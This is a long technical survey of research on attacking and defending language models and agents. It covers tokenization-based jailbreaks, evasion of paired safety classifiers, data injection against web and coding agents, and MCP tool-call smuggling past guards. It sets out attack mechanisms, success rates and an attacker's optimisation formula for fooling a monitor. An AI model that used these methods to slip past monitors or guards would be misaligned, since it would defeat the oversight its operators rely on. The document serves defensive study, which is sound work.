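Another approach, stochastic tokenization, trains a model on many random cuts of the same words to make it less sensitive to how a tokenizer cuts the text. Steger and colleagues started with an existing method, StochasTok, which repeatedly picks a token and splits it in two. This method can't produce every valid cut. To produce re + vol + ution, for instance, it would first have to make "revol" or "volution", and neither is in the vocabulary they used. It also chooses some cuts more often than others.

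An alternative method, Uniform-K, chooses with equal probability among all the valid cuts that differ from the canonical one by a set amount. The methods were tested on a Llama model with about a billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions about the letters in words. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model was 94.0% accurate with canonical tokens, but its accuracy fell by 29.8 percentage points with random cuts. Uniform-K training at its strongest setting removed the drop without reducing accuracy on canonical tokens or slowing the finished model.

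Random cuts are easier to handle than cuts chosen to cause mistakes. When the researchers searched for the most harmful cuts, the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 94% to 6.1%, while the model trained with Uniform-K still got 69.6% right.

Random cuts probably affect ordinary use less than the spelling questions suggest. On six more general tests, they lowered the scores of a larger Llama model without the special training by 1.9 to 7.4 percentage points. Adding ten randomly cut examples to the prompt usually recovered some of the loss, and raised accuracy on the spelling questions from 70.3% to about 82%.

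Steger and colleagues also proved a limit on how far a simplified, one-layer model's output can move in the worst case. The limit is proportional to √*k*, where *k* is the largest number of token changes an attacker may make, so allowing four times as many changes doubles it. Only the accuracy results support the claim that random cuts improve training, since the proof doesn't establish it. Those results all came from question-answering tests, none of which measured whether a model still refused harmful requests.

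### Training the model to give the same answer

Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, measured refusals directly. They also identified a problem with training a model to write randomly cut text. The model then has to predict both the words and the cuts, which raises the lowest loss (prediction error) that it can reach:

lowest loss with random cuts = lowest loss on the words + *H*

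Here *H* is the entropy, or average unpredictability, of the cuts. If the nine valid cuts of "revolution" were equally likely, *H* would be log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. One model trained on heavily cut answers produced non-canonical tokens 42% of the time.

Changing how only the prompt is split into tokens avoids this drawback, because the split gives no information about the answer and so doesn't change the best possible response. Wolf and colleagues used this in a method called consistency training. A frozen copy of the model receives a prompt in canonical tokens, and a second copy receives the same prompt split in other ways. Training adjusts the second copy until it behaves like the first, so nobody has to write or label the correct answers.

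The copies were compared in several ways. Output matching compares the probabilities that the copies assign to each next token in an answer. State matching compares their internal activity at the end of the prompt. The table shows how often three small open models gave unsafe answers to 200 harmful requests under different attacks.

| Model | Attack | Before training | Output matching | State matching |
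|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | Non-canonical tokens | 32.0% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | Text added to the request | 41.0% | 22.5% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | Changed characters | 48.0% | 17.0% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | Non-canonical tokens | 38.5% | 9.5% | 4.0% |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | Text added to the request | 46.5% | 73.5% | 24.5% |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | Changed characters | 8.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
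| OLMo 2 (7B) | Non-canonical tokens | 40.0% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| OLMo 2 (7B) | Text added to the request | 65.5% | 81.6% | 45.5% |
| OLMo 2 (7B) | Changed characters | 50.0% | 41.6% | 46.7% |

Both methods worked well against the attack they were designed for, but output matching made Gemma and OLMo more vulnerable to added text. Added text is the more common problem because anyone can type it into a chat window, while few people can submit token numbers. A text-only service doesn't accept token numbers, so this training could make it more vulnerable to added text without any benefit.

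State matching reduced the success of added text on all three models, but it lowered the smaller ones' test scores sharply. Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 29.3 percentage points. Gemma's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell by 54.1 points. OLMo lost less than five points on each test.

The unsafe-answer rates are probably too high. Llama Guard classified the answers, and the researchers checked 56 that it had labeled unsafe and found 39 harmful. Those answers came from before they corrected an error in their tests. A second automatic judge gave lower rates but still showed an improvement from the training.

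#### What the training depended on

The training needed both harmful prompts and extensive cutting. Training OLMo with output matching on harmless prompts alone left the success rate of non-canonical tokens at 31.5%, and mild cuts left it at 16.5%. With harmful prompts and more extensive cutting, the rate fell to 2.0% in the main experiment.

Wolf and colleagues also examined why unusual tokens weaken refusals. They trained a simple classifier to detect harmful prompts from OLMo's internal activity. It identified every harmful prompt in canonical tokens but only 31.7% of the same prompts under attack. A similar classifier could still often identify the topic of the attacked prompts. The model seems to keep much of the meaning while losing the signal that leads it to refuse. After output matching, the original classifier identified 92.1% of the attacked prompts.

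The improvement carried over to random spelling errors, which don't require access to token numbers. With these errors, the untrained OLMo gave unsafe answers to 19.5% of harmful requests, up from zero. With either method, the trained models stayed at or below 1%. Wolf and colleagues didn't apply the method to a separate filter, so it's unclear whether it would help a small classifier recognise a word such as "pengiun".

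### When two classifiers disagree

An operator can also treat disagreement between two classifiers as a warning. If a filter gives a message a danger score of 0.1 and a second classifier gives it 0.9, at least one of them has probably misread it.

Leong ran a test with DeBERTa as the main filter. An automated attack added short strings of tokens to 100 prompts and changed DeBERTa's verdict from unsafe to safe on 47 of them. DeBERTa's Unigram tokenizer makes it resistant to TokenBreak, but that resistance doesn't protect it from every attack.

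Two more prompts scored as safe both before and after the attack, so DeBERTa would let 49 through in total. Comparing its scores with Llama Guard's raised an alarm on 37 of these, or 75.5%. When Leong added random tokens of the same length instead, the alarm went off on only 12.2%, so it wasn't simply reacting to gibberish. A third classifier, Text-Moderation, caught 46 of the 49, and using it together with Llama Guard caught 48.

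The evidence doesn't show that different tokenizers caused the disagreement, because the two classifiers that disagreed most strongly, Text-Moderation and DeBERTa, belong to the same family. Leong suggests that different tokenizers may make it harder for one attack to fool two classifiers, but didn't test the idea. An operator may therefore be able to match the filter's tokenizer to the main model's and still get a useful warning from a second classifier.

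#### False alarms and informed attackers

Leong set the alarm to trigger on about 5% of clean inputs. On a service that receives a million harmless messages a day, this would mean 50,000 false alarms, and using two extra classifiers could add more. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini performed better as the second classifier. The alarm went off only when GPT-4o-mini called a prompt unsafe and DeBERTa called it safe. This rule flagged 83.7% of the 49 attacked prompts and 0.7% of 1,000 harmless ones, which would still mean about 7,000 false alarms per million harmless messages.

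The method can't detect an attack that fools both classifiers. When Leong simulated an attacker with full access to two closely related classifiers, 11 of 20 prompts ended up scoring as safe on both. Some of those 11 had scored as safe from the start. Of the 13 prompts that both classifiers originally labeled unsafe, the attack succeeded on six.

An attacker might also try to lower the filter's score while keeping the two scores close together. If *A* is the filter's score and *B* the second classifier's, the simulated attacker tried to minimise

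*A* + λ(*B* − *A*)²

where λ sets how much the attacker cares about hiding the disagreement. If *B* doesn't move, this is smallest when *B* − *A* = 1/(2λ). With λ = 2, the gap is 0.25. A second classifier that stays at 1.0 would therefore hold the filter's score at 0.75, which still counts as unsafe.

The method blocked 14 of 20 attacks on the first pair of classifiers but only 3 of 10 on another pair. The calculation assumes that the second score doesn't change and that the attacker uses a particular formula. Leong recommends the method for detecting attackers who aren't trying to avoid it.

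A monitoring system can also fail without an attack. Some newer models reason at length before answering, so a strict output limit may cut them off before they give a score. With a limit of 16 tokens, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each returned no valid scores in 100 attempts. The surrounding software gave the empty replies a default score, much as a system might treat PickleScan's failed scans as clean results. Leong recommends counting an empty reply as a monitor failure.

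## Does a model read structured data the way a parser does?

A parser uses a fixed grammar to find where each field begins and ends, while a language model infers the boundaries from the surrounding text. The model usually gets them right, but someone who controls the text in one field can sometimes make the model read part of it as another field.

### One record, two readers

Suppose a tool returns this comment from a community website:

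```
{"author": "Dana", "role": "visitor", "comment": "The help page should explain what role: editor means."}
```

A JSON parser finds three fields. It treats everything between the comment's opening and closing quotation marks as text, so Dana's role is "visitor" whatever the comment contains. If Dana had typed a quotation mark, the website's software would have escaped it by putting a backslash before it to show that the comment continues.

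A language model receives the whole record as tokens, and "role: editor" arrives in the same stream as the real role. Almost any current model would still say that Dana is a visitor, because the comment only mentions the other role in passing. But punctuation is only one of the clues the model uses, and nothing forces it to treat the comment's text as part of the comment.

### The right task with false data

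*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies how attackers can exploit this. It assumes that the agent, its tools and the websites it visits work properly. The attacker can only write something the agent will later retrieve, such as a product review or an email, but knows the format in which the agent receives it.

A tool result often mixes data that outsiders can't change with data that they can. An email service supplies the sender's address, for example, while the sender writes the body. In agent data injection, the attacker writes text that the model mistakes for the trusted part. If *I* is the user's and developer's instructions, *T* the trusted data, *U* the untrusted data and *A* the attacker's text, the attack succeeds when

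model(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ model(*I*, *T* + *A*, *U*)

When an attacker injects data, the model behaves as if the attacker's text had come from the trusted source, and the agent continues the user's task using a false fact. If the attacker injects an instruction instead, the model behaves as if *A* were part of *I*, and the agent abandons the user's task.

The researchers asked six models simple questions about tool results, such as who wrote the first comment or how many events a calendar contained. The table shows how often the models returned the attacker's data.

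| Model | JSON | Web pages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 40.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

The JSON results are better evidence than the web-agent results that models and parsers read structured data differently. The attacker's punctuation was escaped in the JSON, so a parser would have kept the text in its original field. GPT-5.2 was about as vulnerable when the attack used punctuation that has no structural role in JSON. Web agents often convert a page into a simple list of its elements without escaping anything. The attacker's text could match that list's format exactly, so even a strict parser might have misread it.

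#### Attacks on real agents

Researchers could make three web-browsing agents (Claude in Chrome, Antigravity and Nanobrowser) click the wrong button. In their example, a user asks for a summary of product reviews, and one review contains text that looks like a button for reading more. The agent tries to click it but clicks "Buy Now" instead. The attack failed against ChatGPT Atlas, which gives page elements random identifiers that an attacker can't easily predict.

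The coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI were vulnerable to two other attacks. In one, the agent mistook a stranger's comment for advice from a project's maintainer and ran the command the comment suggested. In the other, the description of a proposed code change contained text that looked like an earlier tool call that had returned harmless code. The agent reviewed that code and accepted the change without examining the real code.

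Asking the user for approval didn't reliably help. Claude in Chrome asked without specifying which element it would click. The coding agents' explanations of their reasoning repeated the misreading and made the action look justified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports, but Nanobrowser hadn't replied when the paper appeared.

#### Defences built for a different attack

Choi and colleagues then tested defences on GPT-5.2 in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. They used 108 data injections and 935 ordinary injected instructions. The data injections succeeded far more often than the instructions, which succeeded at most 0.7% of the time under any defence and 0.2% of the time with no added defence.

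| Defence | What it does | Successful data injections |
|---|---|---|
| None added | Relies on the model's training | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Looks for injected instructions in the input | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Checks whether actions fit the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Makes a plan before reading outside data | 40.7% |
| Random field names | Adds an unpredictable code to each field name | 28.7% |
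| CaMeL, no policy | Uses a separate model to read untrusted data | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal | Also tracks where data came from | 23.1% |
| Progent | Restricts tool calls with a policy | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | Also tracks indirect influence | 0.0% |

Prompt Guard detected none of the 108 data injections because they contained no suspicious commands. AlignmentCheck allowed 94 of them because the agent still appeared to be doing what the user had asked. It flagged the other 14 for human review, but identified the false data as the reason only once.

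Random field names worked well when the attacker had to imitate a particular field, but they didn't prevent an attacker from adding a false entry to a list that the agent then totalled. CaMeL's normal mode had a bug that removed the labels showing where some data had come from.

Strict CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% for the undefended agent. That is too large a loss for most products. Progent completed 81.4% of the tasks, but more than a fifth of the attacks still worked.

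### Text that looks like an event

A model can also mistake a description of an event for the event itself. *Semantic Protocol Confusion* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the example of a redirect, a message from a web server that sends a browser to another address. A browser follows a redirect only when it arrives in the right part of the server's response. If the same words appear in the text of a page, as they might in a programming tutorial, the browser displays them.

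Kaplan served ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, pages containing text that resembled server messages. All except Copilot sometimes acted on the text as if it were a real server message. Text with redirect code 307 often had this effect, while text with code 302 mostly didn't. A browser would have displayed both as ordinary text. Kaplan couldn't explain the difference, but it suggests that the models were responding to associations with the words rather than applying the protocol's rules.

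The post doesn't report how often each assistant failed, and Kaplan says the behaviour isn't a directly exploitable vulnerability on its own. OpenAI called it creative but said it didn't violate the company's security expectations, because Kaplan hadn't shown any harm. Perplexity said Comet already had a classifier for such attacks. Anthropic referred Kaplan to its model safety team, which hadn't responded after three follow-up emails.

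### How models identify a source

AI services put tags around each part of a conversation to separate the user's messages, the model's reasoning and the output of tools. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether models use these tags to identify the source of a piece of text.

Researchers placed identical passages inside different tags and trained simple classifiers to recognise each tag from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers then tagged real user messages as tool output. Across four open models, the classifiers still gave the messages an average probability of 76% to 88% of being user text, because the writing style outweighed the tag.

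How strongly a command registered as user text predicted how agents behaved. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send a private file to an outsider, the command stayed the same and only the text around it changed. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command registered as least like user text and 70% when it registered as most like user text. The four models in the classifier tests had between 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, so the largest commercial models may behave differently.

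### The same words through different channels

A model may also recognise where text came from and trust that source too much. Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Same Payload, Different Channel*, gave ten open models the same malicious instructions in a user's message, in a tool's description (the text that tells the model what the tool does), or in a tool's output.

Their Safety Asymmetry Score is the attack's success rate through the tool minus its success rate in the user's message. A negative score means that the model was less likely to follow the instruction when it came through the tool. The main version of the score makes the same tools available in both cases. DeepSeek V3 followed 45.6% of instructions delivered through tools and 75.9% of those in user messages, for a score of −30.3 percentage points. With no tools available, it followed only 35.0% of the instructions in user messages,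 so using that figure as the baseline would have suggested that it was more likely to follow instructions from tools than from users.

Five of the models were "agent-native", meaning that their developers advertised tool use as a main goal of training. They averaged −11.6 points, compared with −35.8 for the five general-purpose models. Training a model to use tools may therefore make it more likely to obey them. However, one agent-native model, Qwen3 Next, scored −42.2, lower than four of the five general-purpose models.

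The instruction's location made a larger difference. Agent-native models followed 53.3% of instructions in tool descriptions but only 6.7% of those in tool output. For general-purpose models, the figures were 46.0% and 16.7%. The two locations were tested on separate groups of 50 and 24 cases, so differences between the cases may explain part of the gap.

These are differences in trust, not parsing. If a model attributes Dana's comment to an editor, it has misread the record, and a better parser would correct the mistake. But a better parser wouldn't help a model that correctly identifies a tool's description and then obeys a malicious instruction in it, because that model has given the description too much authority. Syed and Yasaei didn't ask the models to identify the source of each instruction, so some misreading could have contributed to their results. Still, the models must have detected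 some difference between the channels, because they responded differently to the same words.

### Can training make the boundaries reliable?

Training can make models better at following instructions from the right source. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI trained GPT-5 mini to prioritize instructions from the system first, then the developer, the user and finally tools. A second model kept looking for messages that would make GPT-5 mini break this order, and short programs graded the answers. Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks to the model, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The model became slightly less useful in ordinary conversation.

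More recent commercial models have done better still. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5's largest gains in agent safety over Opus 4.8 were in resisting prompt injection. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

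These results show that training can greatly reduce the number of injected instructions a model follows, but not that the model can identify where a field ends. GPT-5.2 already resisted almost every injected instruction in Choi and colleagues' test, yet nearly half of the data injections worked. Training specifically on false data might narrow that gap, but the published results for IH-Challenge and Opus 5 don't show whether it would. Training also seems to protect some boundaries better than others. In *IH-Benchmark* (2026), models correctly prioritized system instructions over the user's 84.6% of the time, but the user's over a tool's only 69.6% of the time.

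#### The case for enforcement outside the model

David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that training can ever fully fix prompt injection. Databases once had a similar problem, SQL injection, in which text typed into a form could become a command. Developers can prevent it by sending the command and the typed text separately. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it predicts the next token from everything it receives. The post recommends using conventional software to limit what the system can do.

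Telephone companies made a similar change. Callers could once control the network by whistling, because commands and voices travelled on the same line. A system introduced in the 1980s moved the commands to a separate channel, where whistling had no effect (Schneier on Security, *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, 2024).

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, offer a mathematical argument. Suppose a program tries to determine from a model's internal activity whether a piece of text came from a trusted source, and trusted and untrusted text are equally common. Its lowest possible error rate is

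½ × (1 − *d*)

where *d* measures how different the two kinds of text look inside the model, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. If *d* is 0.98, even the best program will be wrong 1% of the time.

The formula is standard, but the conclusion depends on *d* being less than 1. Pant and colleagues prove this for individual tokens, because a token starts with the same internal representation whatever its source. They only assume it for later stages, where the model has combined each token with its context. Their argument is therefore a good reason not to expect a guarantee from an ordinary model, but it doesn't rule out that training could make errors very rare.

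#### Source labels inside the model

The proof doesn't cover models with a built-in barrier between trusted and untrusted text. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, move toward such a barrier by attaching a source label to every token. The application supplies the labels, so an attacker can't change them by imitating another source's style. The modified model also learns to attend less to outside content when it writes its answer. In the paper's tests, injected instructions almost never succeeded, even with new kinds of attack, and the model remained about as useful as before.

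The design uses only four labels, one of which covers all outside content, so an email's real sender and a false sender in its body would get the same label. A separate label for each field might solve this, since the application could assign the labels with a parser, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test that.

#### What an outside check can cover

Several recent designs leave the model unchanged and control its actions with other software. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) treats every tool call from a coding agent as an untrusted request and checks it against permissions stored outside the conversation. *Agentic AI Defense* (2026) records where data came from and blocks critical actions that untrusted data has influenced. *SPILLWAY* (2026) checks an action's target against the user's request and specific fields in tool results.

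These checks suit decisions that depend on a clearly defined value. When an assistant replies to an email, for example, software can take the address directly from the sender field, so a false sender in the body has no effect. But if a user asks which comment offers the most convincing fix, the model has to interpret text written by strangers. Strict CaMeL's low completion rate shows how much useful work can depend on such text.

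For actions with serious consequences, the evidence favours an outside check, because even the best trained models still fail occasionally and an attacker can keep trying. Training is still useful for the many judgements that can't be reduced to a fixed rule. The outside check also has to parse the model's tool call, and may interpret it differently from the executor's parser.

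## How can one tool call be approved and a different one run?

A guard can approve one tool call while the executor runs another if the two programs parse the same bytes differently. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz call this tool-call smuggling, after the request smuggling that affects web servers. In November 2026 they published tests of how often tool-calling programs parse the same input differently and who could exploit the differences. Someone who could only write text for the model to read had far fewer ways to do so than someone who could alter the call itself.

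### The Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An MCP server offers tools, such as a database search, and the agent's software requests a list of them. According to the MCP documentation, each tool has a name and a schema, a machine-readable description of the arguments it takes. The model uses this information to write a call, which the agent's software sends to the server as a JSON message.

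Different companies often write the agent and the server, in different programming languages. Software kits for each language handle the message format, so most developers never write a parser. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project counts close to half a billion downloads a month for its main kits. The protocol specifies which fields a message contains, but the messages are still JSON, so details such as which value is used when a name is repeated depend on the parser.

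### From the model to the tool

Suppose a library's AI assistant renews a loan, and the model writes these arguments:

```
{"title": "Caf\u00e9 Europa", "card": 9007199254740993, "days": 14}
```

The provider's service first extracts the call from the model's text. OpenAI's *Function calling* documentation shows that the service then returns the arguments as a string of JSON, which the developer's program has to parse again. Some other services parse the arguments before returning them.

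The call may next pass through a gateway, which companies use to connect one agent to several model providers or tool servers. The gateway often parses the arguments and writes them out in another format. It may also turn an MCP call into an ordinary web request. The Agentic AI Foundation describes research on four gateways (Higress, agentgateway, LiteLLM and Unla) in which a tool's arguments could alter other parts of the request during this conversion.

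The agent's SDK and its framework then parse the call, look up the tool and often check the arguments against its schema. The guard parses the call again, and so does the executor, which may insert the values into a command, a file path or a database query. As many as six components can parse the same arguments before the call takes effect.

Some of these steps remove ambiguity. If a framework parses a call with a repeated name and writes it out again, usually only one copy remains, and every later step receives that copy. Names that differ only in capitalisation usually all remain, because most parsers treat them as separate names.

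The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) requires software that sends a call over the web to copy the tool's name from the JSON into a header, so that a gateway can route or authorise the call without parsing the JSON. If the two names differ, a gateway could approve the tool named in the header while the server runs the one named in the JSON. The proposal behind this change therefore requires any server that processes the JSON to reject a call if the names don't match. Older servers don't make this comparison, so the proposal advises gateways that enforce a policy to reject calls using older versions of the protocol instead of trusting their headers.

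### Six decisions in one call

#### Where the call ends

Services often send a call in pieces while the model is still writing it. Anthropic's *Fine-grained tool streaming* documentation describes an option that sends these pieces without checking that they form valid JSON. A response can also reach its length limit partway through an argument, so Anthropic tells developers to wait until the call is complete before parsing it and to handle parsing failures.

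Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz cut tool calls off at ten points and gave the pieces to six parsers. When the cut fell inside the number 12, a parser in the LangChain framework returned 1, a value the model never sent. Another framework passed on the unparsed text, and stricter parsers rejected it. In the library example, the same kind of cut could shorten a 14-day renewal to one day.

vLLM had a stranger problem with calls written in the style of Python code. If an argument appeared twice, its streaming parser could join the end of one value to the other. The result was a file path that appeared nowhere in the original call.

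#### What escapes mean

JSON can represent the letter "é" as `\u00e9`. Every JSON parser turns this back into "é", and all the parsers in the study handled escapes the same way. But some filters search the raw text of a call without parsing it. Such a filter searching for "Café" would miss it in the library call, although the library's software would read the title correctly.

#### Which keys count

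Go programs often use the language's standard JSON package to copy values into named fields. According to Go's documentation, the original version of the package ignores capitalisation when matching keys to fields, so a key called "Days" sets the field "days". A typical Python program treats the two as different keys, so if a call contained only "Days", the program would find no value for "days" and might use its default.

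The newer version of Go's JSON package matches names exactly. According to Go's *encoding/json/v2 Migration Guide*, it also returns an error for duplicate names, which the old version permits. It still ignores fields the program didn't declare unless the developer tells it to reject them.

#### What type a value has

The library card number in the example is 2⁵³ + 1, or about nine quadrillion. Above 2⁵³, a program that stores numbers as floating-point values starts to lose digits, as with the long order number earlier. It would change the card number's final 3 to a 2, and the new number might belong to somebody else's card.

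Programs also differ in whether they accept numbers inside quotation marks or very large whole numbers. The study tested two official MCP kits, left unnamed because its reports to the developers were still open. One kit converted the text "12" into the number 12 and accepted whole numbers above 2⁵³, while the other rejected both.

#### Which schema applies

A schema can give an optional argument a default value. If the library tool has an option to send a reminder and the model leaves it out, one component may add the default while another passes the call on unchanged. Schemas also accept undeclared arguments unless they explicitly forbid them, and some components keep those arguments while others drop them.

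JSON Schema, the language of these descriptions, has several versions that define some keywords differently. MCP uses the 2020-12 version if a schema doesn't name one, but an older validator may apply different rules. Google's Gemini service and OpenAI's strict mode, which forces calls to match a schema, rejected every request with a schema that offered a choice between alternatives, while OpenAI's default mode accepted the same schema.

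#### Which call a result belongs to

A model can request several calls at once, and services give each one an ID so that the software can match it with its result. If the guard checks the calls in order but the executor looks them up by ID, swapping the IDs can attach the guard's approval to the wrong call, even though both programs parse the arguments identically.

Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz tested a response that contained a permitted file read and a forbidden deletion. They tried the original response and five versions with altered IDs or a different order of results, each with three common lookup rules. The deletion ran in 10 of the 18 runs. They wrote the guard and the lookup rules themselves, so the test shows that the mistake is possible, but not that deployed products make it.

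### How often the parsers disagreed

The researchers gave the same inputs to 12 argument parsers and five schema validators, counting different settings of the same software separately. Eleven of the parsers represented deployed software, and 43 of the 55 possible pairs of these disagreed about at least one of 22 inputs with repeated or disguised keys. A disguised key is spelled differently from another key, but some parsers treat the two as the same.

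Two design choices explain the pattern: which copy of a repeated key a parser uses, and which spellings it treats as the same name. The programming language did not reliably predict how a parser behaved. Two parsers written in Go gave different results on some of the inputs, while the two official MCP kits gave the same results on all 22.

At least one kit accepted each of 22 inputs that tested types, and the other kit rejected 21 of them. Twenty of those 21 were whole numbers too large for 64 bits, so the result mostly repeats one difference. A rejection also usually makes the call fail, which is safer than both kits accepting the input with different values.

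The researchers designed all these inputs to cause trouble. No pair disagreed on ordinary inputs, so 43 out of 55 measures how many pairs can disagree, not how often they do in normal use.

Default values are more likely to cause mismatches in normal use. For one tool with an optional argument, five of six commercial models left the argument out in all 40 of their calls. A component that filled in the default therefore had a different call from one that didn't, even without an attacker. OpenAI's strict mode avoided this by requiring the model to supply every argument.

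To see how common such schemas are, the researchers collected descriptions of 5,778 tools from 106 MCP servers, most of them among the most-used on Smithery, a public registry. Of the 4,693 distinct schemas, 558 (11.9%) led to different results depending on the software. In 17 cases, the validators disagreed about whether the schema itself was valid. In the other 541, the only difference was whether a component filled in the defaults. That may be harmless, but it matters if a default changes what the tool does and is missing from the call the guard checks.

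All 5,778 tools also accepted undeclared arguments. A guard that checks only declared arguments could therefore approve a call without checking everything in it.

### Three positions for an attacker

The study tested three places from which an attacker could exploit these differences. Each gives the attacker control over different data, so the results for one don't apply to the others.

| Position | What the attacker writes | What worked in the tests | Main obstacle |
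|---|---|---|---|
| Network path | The bytes of the call, after the model has produced it | The guard approved one call and the executor ran another | The attacker needs control of a gateway or proxy in the right place |
| Content | A document or web page that the model reads | Malformed JSON reached a tool inside a text argument | No model put the malformed structure into the call itself |
| Tool server | A tool's schema, and in most tests also a document | The model sent the user's data in an added argument | The agent must be connected to the attacker's server |

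#### Changing the call on its way

The most direct demonstration used a simulated airline from τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for AI agents. A user asked to cancel a reservation, and a compromised gateway changed the call. The guard read the user's own reservation in the altered call and approved the cancellation. The executor read another customer's reservation in the same call, cancelled it and refunded $1,203.

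The two programs read the same call differently because the guard's parser ignored capitalisation and the executor's didn't. The guard used Go's original JSON package and the executor was an official MCP SDK, both with default settings. When the researchers openly requested the other customer's reservation, the guard correctly blocked the request.

In a second demonstration, the guard checked the declared arguments of a tool that runs code, while an undeclared argument reached the computer's command line. The official MCP kits drop undeclared arguments, so this attack needed another component that passes every argument on, a behaviour the researchers had found in the source code of deployed gateways. In a third demonstration, a forbidden file name with one escaped letter got past a filter that searched only the raw text.

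An attacker who controls a gateway can openly rewrite tool calls, and earlier research found gateways that do this. A guard further along can reject those calls, but smuggling gets past it because the guard still parses the altered bytes as an acceptable call.

How much smuggling helps an attacker also depends on their place on the path. An attacker who controls the connection between the guard and the executor can change the call after it is approved and doesn't need an ambiguous one. If another component parses and rewrites the call before it reaches the guard, it may remove the repeated key or escape that the attack relies on. The demonstrations placed the attacker after the last such component. The guards used real parsers or searched the raw text, but the researchers wrote the guards' policies, so the results don't show how many companies have a vulnerable setup.

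#### Writing something the model reads

Far more people can publish a web page than take over a gateway, so Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz tested whether ten models would copy malformed structure from a document into a tool call. Six of the models were commercial, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, and four were open. The document contained repeated keys, disguised keys and other unusual forms, along with an instruction to copy its values exactly.

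In 250 trials, no model put any of this structure into the call itself. Each call had one value per key, even though the document told the model to let later values win, which encourages repeated keys. In another 120 trials, the wording asked for both copies, and still no call repeated a key.

The evidence is stronger for OpenAI's two models and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, because they were the only ones whose original text the researchers could inspect. For the other seven, the service had already parsed or rewritten the call, so a repeated key could have disappeared before the researchers received it. Losing the key this way would still block the attack through those services, but a company running the same open model with different software might not be protected.

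They also repeated the forbidden-file test with a model writing the call. Of 120 trials, 100 produced a call with the attacker's file name in some form. The guard refused 72 because the model had written the name plainly. It allowed the other 28, but none created the forbidden file. In most of those, the model had copied the escape as ordinary characters, so the executor created a harmless file with an odd name.

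Text arguments were different. Some tools accept a whole JSON document, such as a settings file, as a single string and parse it separately. The first parser treats the document as ordinary text, so the structure inside it doesn't affect the call. When asked to copy a settings document exactly, the models kept a repeated key in 81 of 86 calls and an oddly capitalised key in 82 of 84.

The researchers then gave those calls to a guard written in Python and an executor written in Go. With the capitalised key, the guard approved the harmless value and the executor used the attacker's value in 82 of 84 cases. An escaped file name also survived in 72 of 84 calls and got past a filter that searched the raw text.

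These rates show that the models copied the document reliably when told to copy it exactly. The researchers tested the guard and executor afterwards with saved calls. The opportunity may be uncommon, since only 24 of the 5,778 tools (about 0.4%) described an argument as JSON text. The true number could be higher because none of the schemas had a formal way to mark such arguments.

A model that resists prompt injection may still copy the text. In one comparison, the open model Qwen3.8-27B never followed a document's instruction to change an argument to "delete", but it copied an escaped version of the word in 19 of 25 trials. Llama 3.3 70B followed the instruction every time but never copied the escaped word.

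#### Running the tool server

Whoever runs an MCP server can write its tools' schemas. In the study's test, a malicious server offered a familiar file-reading tool under its usual name, but with one added argument. A shared note that the agent read contained instructions for filling it in. Three models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B) sent the name of the user's workstation through the added argument in 29 of 30 trials.

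In those trials, the user told the model to follow the note exactly, which made the attack easier. With more neutral requests, the models still sent out the workstation's name in 23 of 30 trials. Without the note, the schema led the models to fill in the argument in 24 of 25 trials, but never with the workstation's name, so the note determined which value they sent.

The researchers repeated the attack with ten τ-bench tools. The user's email address reached the server in 133 of 150 attempts. In the other 17, Anthropic's safety classifier blocked the request to Claude Opus 5.5 before the model could answer.

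The guard approved all the successful calls because it used the original tool's schema, which accepted undeclared arguments. It checked the file path but ignored the added argument, which carried the data. The attack would work even if both programs parsed every byte the same way.

The guard had also looked up its schema by the tool's name. The MCP documentation warns that a tool's name is unique only within one server and advises software that combines several servers to add something to each name to tell the tools apart. Adding the server's name isn't enough to identify the right schema, because server names aren't guaranteed to be unique either.

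### Two fixes to the MCP Go kit

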